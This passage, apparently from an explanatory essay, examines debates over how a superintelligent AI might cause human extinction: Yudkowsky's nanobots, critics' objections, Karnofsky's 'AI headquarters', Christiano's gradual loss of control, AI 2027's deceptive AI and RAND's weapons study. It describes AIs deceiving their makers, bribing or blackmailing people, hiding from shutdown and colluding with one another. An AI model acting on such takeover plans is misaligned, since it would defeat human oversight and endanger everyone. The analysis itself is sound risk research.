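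Transformer's *Book Review* is more sympathetic. The reviewer praised the explanation of why nobody can predict a superintelligence's method, and agreed that AI companies treat the danger far too casually. The complaint was mostly about style. The reviewer thought that writing that keeps "lapsing into fantasy-novel flourishes" does not "project competence", and that this matters more when Yudkowsky and Soares are asking governments to monitor computer chips and back a treaty with the threat of bombing data centres. The reviewer also wished that the book had used more of the growing evidence from real AI systems.

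Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and author of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, objects that extinction scenarios contain too little detail about the killing. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he accepts that superintelligence is possible but complains that these scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then give the killing "two or three vague paragraphs". He asks how an AI would haul enough material around the world to replace human industry, and how it would prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

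Kaveh's main example was *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which the AI builds factories and robots. Yudkowsky's machines would avoid the haulage problem because they would make themselves out of air and sunlight, so Kaveh's question becomes whether anyone could build them.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes popular books about technology, is sometimes grouped with these critics, but his complaint is about the prediction of superintelligence itself, not nanobots. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025), he described a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining why anyone would be expected to clone one. Newport thought Yudkowsky had left out the same step in a recent interview. He said that defenders of superintelligence, when pressed, describe AIs that build smarter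 AIs "until suddenly we have Skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

A safety researcher posting as Steven replied in the comments under the essay. He argued that talks about fences would be quite reasonable if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, the optimists and sceptics among them disagreed only about whether it would take five years or fifteen, and some founders of the field warned of human extinction. Steven does not expect the current kind of AI to become superintelligent, so he was not defending an industry forecast. Newport's demand for an argument is fair, but he also cited the limited programming ability of the AI models of 2025 as a sign that superintelligence was far off, and that evidence is weaker now that models have improved greatly at programming.

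### The review of 81 papers

Bloggers and novelists are easy to accuse of writing fiction, so it is useful to know whether academic work is any better. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined papers about AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or control of its future. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit left 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers.

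The researchers describe these fears as "once confined to science fiction" and now influential in politics, citing, among other examples, a 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction. They found that many papers assumed AI would become conscious or self-aware without showing how. Others gave exact-looking probabilities for events that nobody knows how to measure. Almost none discussed the chips, server farms, money and politics that any AI would depend on. The researchers concluded that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

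The review is good evidence that much of the academic literature rests on weak foundations, but much weaker evidence about the influence of science fiction. Bareis and colleagues asked how papers define AI, how they treat time and probability, and which background conditions they mention. They did not trace ideas back to particular novels or films, so their remark about fiction was a starting point rather than a finding. They also deliberately excluded books and blogs, where most of the nanobot story's history took place.

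Their point about chips and server farms does apply to nanobots, which are Yudkowsky's explanation of how an AI could do without human industry. A sceptic could reply that he has only assumed the problem can be solved.

### Words that put off people who know the science

Yudkowsky invented the term "diamondoid bacteria", which people might reasonably mistake for one from nanotechnology research. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal called inventing it "extremely unwise", because a curious reader who looks it up will find nothing and conclude that Yudkowsky is making things up. One reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that earlier writing on nanotechnology had considered self-copying machines made from the elements of the air and powered by sunlight, so only the name was new.

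Yudkowsky's replacement phrase, "covalently bonded" bacteria, also drew criticism because ordinary bacteria contain many covalent bonds too. titotal complained that the phrase did not distinguish the imagined machines from the bacteria in anyone's stomach.

In a second essay, titotal turned this into a wider warning about a "gullibility filter". Yudkowsky had said for years that weak forces hold proteins together, "rather than covalent bonds". titotal argued that anyone who had studied chemistry or biology would suspect this was nonsense and probably ignore whatever Yudkowsky said next. People who check claims for themselves would also leave, while those who trust anything that sounds scientific would stay, so a movement that recruited this way would become steadily more credulous.

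This is plausible, but titotal offered no figures to show that it has happened. Not all the scientists who responded reacted that way. One reader with a chemistry degree agreed with titotal and was disappointed that nobody had raised the problem sooner. A computational protein engineer thought Yudkowsky's comparison of those forces to static cling was literally wrong but a pretty good analogy, and had understood what he meant. These replies are not a proper test, because scientists who had given up on the movement in disgust were unlikely to be reading its forum.

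Yudkowsky replied that he had been talking about the weakest links, which determine how strong a structure is. He said he was writing for people who assume that living things must be softer than machines, and that he needed a simple physical reason why this is not so. He withdrew one of his sentences as badly put. titotal answered with a two-sentence version of the explanation, which said that proteins are long chains held in shape by a variety of forces, some of them weak. A diamond-like machine would have no such weak points.

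A later section covers whether Yudkowsky's chemistry was wrong or only loosely worded. He could have been accurate in almost as few words, as titotal's version shows, and that version supports the scenario just as well as his wording did. The mistake, if it was one, is therefore a reason to be wary of Yudkowsky as an explainer of science, but it doesn't weaken the idea of strong, self-copying machines.

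### The feeling that it is not real

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on AI risk, has described struggling to take the danger seriously. When he first heard about it at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He associated nuclear war with charred cities and pandemics with body bags. "When I thought about AI risk, I imagined, um … nano-bots?" he wrote in 2023, adding that he was not good at imagining them. Late one night he asked somebody at the Oxford institute where he worked how to picture an AI killing us, and the person answered "whirling knives".

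Carlsmith once took this sense of unreality as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because people often don't feel the reality of what they already know. Young men who went to war expecting in theory to see friends die have still been shocked when it happened. Everybody knows they will die, but a diagnosis can make it feel like news. He quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

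He also thinks the feeling had distorted his numbers. His report put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. If the catastrophe can only happen when such AI exists, its chance in that case is

0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 per cent. He was in effect saying that he could stand in front of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion and feel 92 per cent sure that humanity would be all right. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and decided that 5 per cent had been too low.

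More generally, the rules of probability imply that someone with consistent beliefs should never see more than a 1 in 10 chance of later raising a probability estimate tenfold. Someone who laughs at AI risk and puts it at 1 in 1,000 should therefore be at least 90 per cent sure that their estimate will never reach 1 in 100. People who expect that they would stop laughing once they met a much more capable AI should raise their estimate now.

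Carlsmith warns that people who ask you to ignore your instincts are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence. He also mocks a habit among the most worried of saying that their theory predicts nothing before everyone dies, then taking credit when something alarming happens earlier. Nanobots feel unreal because listeners cannot picture them, which is a problem for anyone using them to explain the danger. That feeling reflects the limits of human imagination much more than any flaw in the argument.

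### What ridicule can show

A new round of mockery began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Brian Phillips responded in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) with a sports-style knockout bracket, which he called "the most scientific tool in existence". The physicist Mano Singham (2026) returned to the question the nanobots were supposed to answer in *How could AI kill everyone?* In November, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose title echoes Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war.

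Some of the mockery is about motives. The summary of *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, called the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The technology critic Paris Marx has written of a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products seem more powerful than they are. This suspicion may be fair to companies that sell AI, but it fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he wants governments to ban what those companies are trying to build. A seller's motive would not make the claim false either.

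In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), Alex Wennerberg described asking Marx at a book event why campaigners against data centres have so little to do with those who fear extinction. The audience laughed. Wennerberg's own example of an extinction scenario came from *AI 2027*, which uses biological weapons and drones. One audience's reaction to a question about activists is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may laugh at extinction whatever the weapon, and that dropping the nanobots might not help much.

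Whether a claim sounds like science fiction is weak evidence of whether it is true. Most descriptions of a very different future sound that way, including the ones that turn out to be right. Carlsmith once failed to imagine that people would simply talk to AIs and be understood, partly because he assumed the real future could not resemble a film.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, opens with an example of an outlandish fear being taken seriously. In 1945 somebody asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere by making its nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists calculated whether such a reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the relevant laws fairly well. Cegłowski called AI takeover a "staple scifi trope", but he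 thought it deserved a proper answer because enough serious people believed in it, and he set out the premises of their argument.

The nanobots are one of the few parts of Yudkowsky's case that outside experts can check. Chemists and physicists can examine claims about proteins and diamond, but nobody can use calculations to test claims about the goals of a future superintelligence. Critics therefore reasonably treat his accuracy about nanobots as a guide to the parts they cannot check.

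The strength of this reasoning depends on how often careful writers make errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one careful writer in ten would make a basic error in a science they were explaining, and that five careless writers in ten would. If you start by thinking a writer is equally likely to be careful or careless, finding an error makes the odds five to one that the writer is careless. But careful writers may slip more often than that. A reader who defended Yudkowsky said that the average physics textbook contains several small mistakes. If four careful writers in ten would make the error, the odds move only to five to four.

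Torres adds some older failures, saying that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010, and thought his own institute would build a superintelligence around the same date. The nanotechnology prediction is especially relevant because it was badly wrong about the same technology as the example. In Yudkowsky's favor, the Spectator's reviewer credits him as one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously, and Collier notes that he has admitted his mistake in doubting neural networks, the technique behind today's AI.

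These errors are a better reason for doubt than the long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky became known for, which has no bearing on his knowledge of chemistry. Reviewers like to mention it anyway. A 2025 review in Arc repeated an old joke by the blogger Scott Alexander that the fate of humanity was "in the hands of a guy who writes crossover fan-fiction", though Alexander recommends the 2025 book to general readers.

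A speaker's bad record gives readers less reason to take their word, so it matters most for claims that readers have to take on trust, such as what a superintelligence could build in a week. It matters much less for steps that readers can judge for themselves, and even less for warnings from people like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose standing comes from their own work on neural networks. The wider field is not fully independent of Yudkowsky, though. Collier thinks most people who work on AI safety probably chose to do so because of him, which would make their agreement with him weaker support than agreement from the same number of independent people.

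## Why some who accept the risk prefer ordinary mechanisms

Some people who think AI could destroy humanity prefer to leave nanobots out of their explanations. They believe a hostile AI could take over using things that already exist, such as diseases, weapons, money, robots and people willing to help it. The listener then has to accept a hostile AI, but not a strange new technology as well. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* tries to describe a takeover in a world where neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology is possible. The post notes that many people doubt both, and so find a story that needs both very hard to believe.

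A drawback of leaving out the nanobots is that most alternatives are slower and give people more chances to notice. The nanobots let Yudkowsky's AI work secretly, quickly and without human help, and ordinary means rarely allow all three.

### Hundreds of millions of workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. By defeat he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He left aside why AIs would want to do this, and asked readers to suppose that people had somehow built AIs that worked together to overthrow humanity.

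His argument depends on how many AIs there would be. Developing a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and the computers are still there afterwards. Karnofsky used estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposed that developing the first AI with human-level skills would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The same computers could then run a single copy for

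10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. They could equally run about 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so their number would keep growing.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs to run. Karnofsky assumed about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and with her figure the same computers would support only about 30 million copies. He notes that her central estimate of the computing power needed for development was also higher than his, which would push the number of copies back up. Even 30 million skilled workers who never sleep would outnumber any army many times over.

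Karnofsky argues that because people could still switch off the computers, the AIs would first need a safe place to operate, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, bribe or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, and since the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything odd. They might also trick a company into thinking its own servers were doing useful work. From there they could make money, build robots and develop weapons. Most of the AIs would behave well in the meantime, much as people who hate their government mostly avoid attacking it until a revolution has a real chance.

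Karnofsky expected some warning signs, such as AIs caught stealing or lying. He doubted that these would be enough, because people in civil wars can start fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity.

He thinks severely limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger either, and quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If the world had plenty of computers but few AIs, a single AI that broke into enough of the computers could copy itself and face little competition.

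The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that the AIs would cooperate. He says that rivalry between companies and governments would not protect people if all their AIs sided with each other, and adds in a footnote that AIs could coordinate by email, among other ways. That explains how they could communicate, but not why they would agree. Copies of one system might well share the same goals, but AIs from rival companies might not, and one of them could gain by exposing another. His argument does not require an unproven technology, but it does require a very large number of AIs to conspire and stay loyal to one another.

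### Losing control without a battle

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a less dramatic route to AI catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019), without naming a weapon. He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

The first half of Christiano's essay is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a machine to improve any number that people can check quickly, such as a company's profits or the count of reported crimes. Training a machine to make a company useful or a city safe is much harder, because those things are harder to measure. As machines make more of the decisions, police forces might lower the crime figures by suppressing complaints, and investors might rely on automated advisers that manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something. People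 would get richer for a while, and Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

In the second half, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to get it. Rewarding systems that seem nice would favour the ones best at seeming nice. Such systems would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might set off that failure. It might also happen without violence, if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

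Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely", which is a good reason not to specify a weapon. His own scenario needs no secret laboratory or planned attack, but it is harder to picture and does not explain why people would die. Other writers have offered explanations. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, automated companies become so well defended, and so involved in meeting people's basic needs, that nobody can stop them as they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

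### Electricity, chips and repairs

An AI that killed everyone would still need the electricity, chips and repairs that people supply to keep running. A pandemic that killed everyone, for example, would also shut down the power stations. Anyone who tells this kind of story therefore has to explain who or what would do this work afterwards. Christiano's gradual version mostly avoids the problem.

Nanobots were supposed to solve this problem, keep the preparations hidden and make the attack sudden. The forum post on robotic infrastructure adds that they might give the AI better computers than today's chips, which would keep it ahead of rival AIs. Without them, the AI would have to build ordinary robots and factories, which people could see and bomb.

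The writer proposes three steps that avoid nanotechnology. An AI first gains power in one country, ruling through human puppets. It then builds robots there, and finally attacks the rest of the world with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The second step might take around a year, and chip factories would be the hardest part because they are complicated. The robots would have to build more robots until their economy was about as large as the world's. The writer suggests building underground, but admits that something so big would be hard to hide. Other AIs might also use the delay to take over other countries.

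The robots are necessary only if the AI wants to outlive humanity. The writer points out that an AI that did not care about surviving could kill everyone without robots, and one that was content to rule people would not need to kill them.

Ordinary machinery would also multiply much more slowly. At the doubling time Drexler calculated, nanofactories could grow a thousandfold (ten doublings) in a little over a day. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, notes that a modern car factory takes a little less than a year to make its own weight in cars. If robots and their factories doubled about once a year, they would take about ten years to grow a thousandfold. Takeover stories that rely on ordinary machinery therefore usually begin with factories that people have already built.

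### The robots in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their robot economy to the Second World War, when car makers switched to making tanks and aircraft. In their story, the most capable AI, owned by a fictional American company called OpenBrain, persuades the American armed forces that China is developing terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special zones where AI plans the factories and most regulations do not apply. Human workers build the factories, following instructions from the AI on their phones. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month.

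In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces them with a single new AI they designed together. People think it will serve both countries, but it has inherited its makers' goals. By 2030 the robots have filled the zones and much of the ocean. To take the land where people live, the AI releases several engineered diseases and sends drones to kill the survivors.

The authors were careful not to make the AI's persuasion seem magical. They think a superintelligence might be able to talk anyone into anything, but they left this out because such claims make readers sceptical. They say the story would still work if the AI were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Other writers treat nanobots in much the same way, leaving out the most extreme possibility and relying on something familiar.

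The story has many warning signs. In the autumn of 2027, tests suggest that OpenBrain's AI is deceiving its makers. Somebody leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*, and foreign governments demand a pause. A committee of officials and executives votes six to four to continue. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any real chance of keeping control, which is before the robot zones exist and about two and a half years before anyone dies of the diseases.

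People can therefore see the factories, but this does not help, because by then the AI has cured diseases, made people rich and become the most trusted adviser in government, and earlier predictions of disaster have made its critics look foolish. Whether readers find this part convincing will depend on how they expect governments to behave. Kraus's objection to the Sable story, that a catastrophe can look inevitable because everyone in it is careless, could also be made here. But Kokotajlo and colleagues make the carelessness explicit, and they wrote a second ending in which the committee slows down and a small group of humans keeps control.

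They wanted a detailed mechanism although they were unsure of it. They accept the comparison with a stronger chess player, but say a story that ended with the AI winning in some unspecified way would lose much of its value. Working out the details forced them to think more concretely about each side's position. They say they are not particularly attached to this version, and invite readers to write their own, starting wherever this one seems wrong to them. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that they had moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034 and no longer gave a date for extinction.

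*AI 2027* does use self-copying organisms as a comparison. Populations of plants and insects can double in weeks, and bacteria in hours, and the scenario suggests that a robot economy might eventually resemble a new kind of alga that covers the oceans in two months. Such an economy would be much closer to Yudkowsky's machines, but the AI in the story does not need it to win.

Another 2025 story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, is less clearly an alternative to nanotechnology. Most people in it die from an engineered mould and ordinary warfare, but the AI, U3, first has to invent molecular tools that nobody has yet built. An author who chooses a biological weapon because it sounds familiar may still need an unproven technology to make it deadly enough. The Sable story leaves the invention of such technology until near the end.

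### RAND tests the familiar weapons

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction using known weapons. Its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis.

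They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate. For each, they asked whether an AI trying to kill everyone could succeed, not whether it would try. Only the death of every human counted as success, and Vermeer thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species.

Nuclear weapons were not enough on those terms. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but there are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to kill everyone. The team calculated that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there were too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

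Diseases were more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought that someone could probably design a combination of diseases that came closer to killing everyone, and that an AI could spread them around the world. However, the AI would have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

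Ordinary carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat, and enough of them could. The RAND report called this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' caveat that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it. A human government could in principle do the same. An AI would have to organise a huge industry and hide its purpose.

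The researchers found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of important physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. The nanobots were meant to provide the last of these. In a scenario where drones spread a disease, the researchers wrote that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

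A disease alone would probably not kill everyone. The AI would need robots to hunt the survivors and run the power stations, and it would need them before the attack. In *AI 2027*, drones hunt the survivors. A story with a pandemic but no robots may describe an enormous catastrophe, but it does not explain extinction or how the AI stays in power afterwards.

The researchers examined each method mostly on its own but acknowledged that an attacker might combine several. They noted, for example, that a disease would not need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres.

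The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such dangers, replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It complained that the researchers gave no reason why a much cleverer AI would confine itself to three methods. It also argued that extinction was the wrong test, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that had taken control could kill the rest later, by any method and at any speed.

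The Rotterdam example shows that taking over a country may require far fewer deaths than wiping it out. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities, so the example does not show how an AI would get an army. A commenter on the reply similarly complained that it "could have done with a concrete example". The Observatory had suggested that an AI might manipulate the news, steal from banks or hire people, but did not explain any of these in detail.

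### When the listener wants to fix the example

Vermeer ended his article by recommending fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. He called these measures a "surefire" way to lower the risk of extinction, from AI or anything else. He also supported research on AI safety, but opposed halting AI development because people would lose too many of its benefits.

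Defenders of the nanobot example can warn that if someone explains the danger of superintelligence with a pandemic, the listener may reasonably conclude that the answer is to prepare for pandemics. People like Yudkowsky think what matters is whether anyone builds a superintelligence, because one with a route blocked would look for another. An unfamiliar weapon is less likely to leave that impression, because no government department is already responsible for defending against it.

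Familiar weapons can also shift attention from what an AI might do to what people might do with one. Karnofsky opened his essay by observing that people instinctively think of human misuse and find the idea of AI itself going to war comical. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon's warning, shows how easily the two are confused. Its list of what a rogue AI might do includes developing biological or chemical weapons for human criminals, crippling infrastructure with a cyberattack and centralising power until civilisation collapses, but not nanobots. The possible remedies it mentions include nine measures RAND had proposed to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. Those measures might stop human attackers, but they would do little about an AI with its own plans.

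Official documents tend to use familiar categories too. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a guide for American policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, names cyberattacks, faked media and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Like the Axios article, it lists dangers without describing how an AI would take over.

However, any story detailed enough to be convincing gives people something to guard against, so replacing a pandemic with nanobots would not prevent narrow fixes. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets its first proteins from commercial laboratories, and the forum post on robotic infrastructure suggests closing laboratories that make DNA or building equipment to detect nanobots.

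Some of those precautions would also be useful. An AI only somewhat more capable than people might have few good options, and losing each one would delay it or expose it to discovery. Preparing for pandemics would save lives even if no AI ever attacked anyone. The defenders' reply is strongest for the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky has in mind and much weaker for the many human-level AIs that Karnofsky describes.

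Some people who take AI risk seriously also criticize pandemic stories. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that death by biological weapons was "far from the slam-dunk" that Kokotajlo and colleagues described. He objected that only one side in the story has the advantages of AI, and asked what would happen if the defenders had them too. He wanted individuals to have AIs that ran on their own computers and were explicitly loyal to them.

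In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum post that linked to the essay, Kokotajlo replied that in this ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The defenders would be relying on AIs that might share the attacker's goals. This returns to Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs would side with each other. If they did, giving everyone a personal AI would help the attacker, but otherwise a pandemic would be much less likely to kill everyone.

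## Could diamond-like self-copying machines be built?

Diseases, drones and factories already exist, but nobody has built a machine like the one Yudkowsky describes. Self-copying machinery is certainly possible, because bacteria are an example of it. People disagree about whether anyone could make such machines out of diamond-like material by pressing molecules together one after another, and whether the result would be much better than a living cell.

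### Letting go of two atoms

In the basic operation, a tool picks up two joined carbon atoms, sets them on a diamond surface and lets go. The tool can't hold single atoms by friction, as a bricklayer holds a brick. It can hold the carbon only by forming a chemical bond with it, and the carbon must then bond to the surface before the tool pulls away. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand off, which may pull the brick away too.

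In the 2000s a group that included Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two leading advocates of Drexler's ideas, simulated the operation on a computer. The simulated tool was a small diamond-like cage. Germanium atoms at two of its corners held the carbon pair, and the group hoped they would release it easily. The researchers calculated the energy of each stage with density functional theory, a standard way of approximating how electrons behave in a group of atoms.

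Putting the carbon down was easy, because the energy fell by about 3 electronvolts (eV) as the carbon bonded to the diamond. Pulling the tool away meant crossing a barrier of about 5 eV, 200 times the roughly 0.025 eV that thermal motion supplies at room temperature, so a machine would have to do the pulling. titotal estimated that a machine could supply that energy. The main difficulty was that the tool could also come away with the carbon still attached, which took less energy than leaving it behind.

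In the group's simulations of the atoms' movement, the germanium tool failed to deposit its carbon in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. The group thought one success in five was enough for a proof of concept, though useless for manufacturing. In a later paper, members of the group reported that the germanium tool placed the carbon every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found it odd that the atoms always ended up in the higher-energy arrangement, but did not know enough about how such simulations handle pulling to say that the result was wrong.

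The simulations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if they touched, and that a loaded tool brushing against another would tear hydrogen atoms off it and spoil its own load. A nanofactory would use an enormous number of tools at once and would have to keep them apart.

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, had raised similar doubts in a public argument with Drexler. He thought a molecular hand would stick to the atoms it was moving, and that there would be no room around a reaction for all the fingers needed to control it. He argued that anything that could control a reaction so closely would have to be much like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up reactions, and that enzymes work in water. Drexler's supporters replied that mechanosynthesis uses a single reactive tip and no fingers, so Smalley had attacked an unworkable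 design of his own invention.

### Ten months on diamond

Freitas and Merkle had informally started the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000 to find out whether the idea would work. According to the collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it had 25 participants at 13 institutions by 2010. They planned to build a working prototype of diamond mechanosynthesis, then develop programmable assembly of complicated structures, and finally run huge numbers of assembly lines side by side. They expected to finish this by 2023 and have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

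The plan was very ambitious. The collaboration estimated that one medical robot about a thousandth of a millimetre across might contain millions of parts and many billions of atoms. Its projection assumed ideal funding of 1 to 5 million dollars a year, but the participants' donated time and equipment came to about 200,000 dollars a year in 2001–07 and about 800,000 a year in 2008–10.

Nearly all of them worked on theory. In 2007 they finished a three-year study of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences, including those needed to reload the tools. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had criticised the proposals in a debate in 2004, asking, for example, how one tool was supposed to find another. He also knew from his own work that molecules often stick permanently to the microscope tip pushing them.

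Moriarty's experiments began in 2008 with British public funding. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got no more than a few blurred images. They were using an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with an extremely fine tip, and the last few atoms of the tip easily become disordered. On silicon, a researcher can restore them with voltage pulses or by pressing the tip into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond was also much harder to prepare than silicon, which only needs to be heated to about 1,200°C and cooled.

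Without clear images, the team could not have told whether an operation had worked. They switched to silicon, where they did much better and used mechanical force to flip surface atoms back and forth. This is a kind of mechanosynthesis, but it adds no atoms. The calculations about the best tool for placing carbon on diamond did not help, because the problems came from the microscope tips and the surfaces.

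titotal could find almost nothing published on the subject after 2013. In 2023 titotal called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that at the current pace a nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. Moriarty thought the world was a "long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers had been sliding atoms across surfaces since 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon, but he said that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

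### A bad record of forecasts

Enthusiasts had expected far more by then. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler had been suggesting roughly 2015 for molecular nanotechnology, and himself guessed that it would come no later than 2010. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, according to *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration thought that medical robots made of diamond-like material might be possible by the 2020s.

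People disagree about why these forecasts failed. In *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an online discussion of Drexler's missed date, one reader thought he had underestimated how much basic science remained, since atoms come in fixed sizes and allow only a limited range of shapes. Another blamed a general loss of ability to carry out very large projects. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, treats the episode as a warning about Silicon Valley's "magical thinking". He recalls that in 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was so worried about new technologies that he called for limits on pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

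Ball's warning is a good reason to distrust dates from enthusiasts, including Yudkowsky. The missed dates are weaker evidence about what physics allows, because for most of this period a few dozen people worked on diamond mechanosynthesis, largely unpaid, and one laboratory tried the experiment for less than a year.

### Carbon on silicon

Part of the research had moved into a company and continued there. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on the chemist Damian Allis's website, Somewhereville, describes how he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of its recent papers. The company filed patents, which few people outside the field would think to search for.

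CBN began to release experimental results in 2025. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) announced a molecule that stands on a silicon surface and holds out a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, about the smallest building block possible. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) illustrates the next experiment, in which a similar molecule pulled a chosen hydrogen atom off silicon.

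An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope passes a sharp metal needle over a flat surface and measures a tiny current across the gap. The needle is a poor tool for exact chemistry because nobody can be sure how the atoms at its end are arranged. CBN in effect turned the microscope upside down. Its probe is a flat silicon chip, which is also the object under construction, and the needles are identical molecules standing upright on the opposite surface. Each molecule has three legs and a body of adamantane, the simplest diamondoid in the chemist's sense, with one germanium atom in the cage. On top is a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom.

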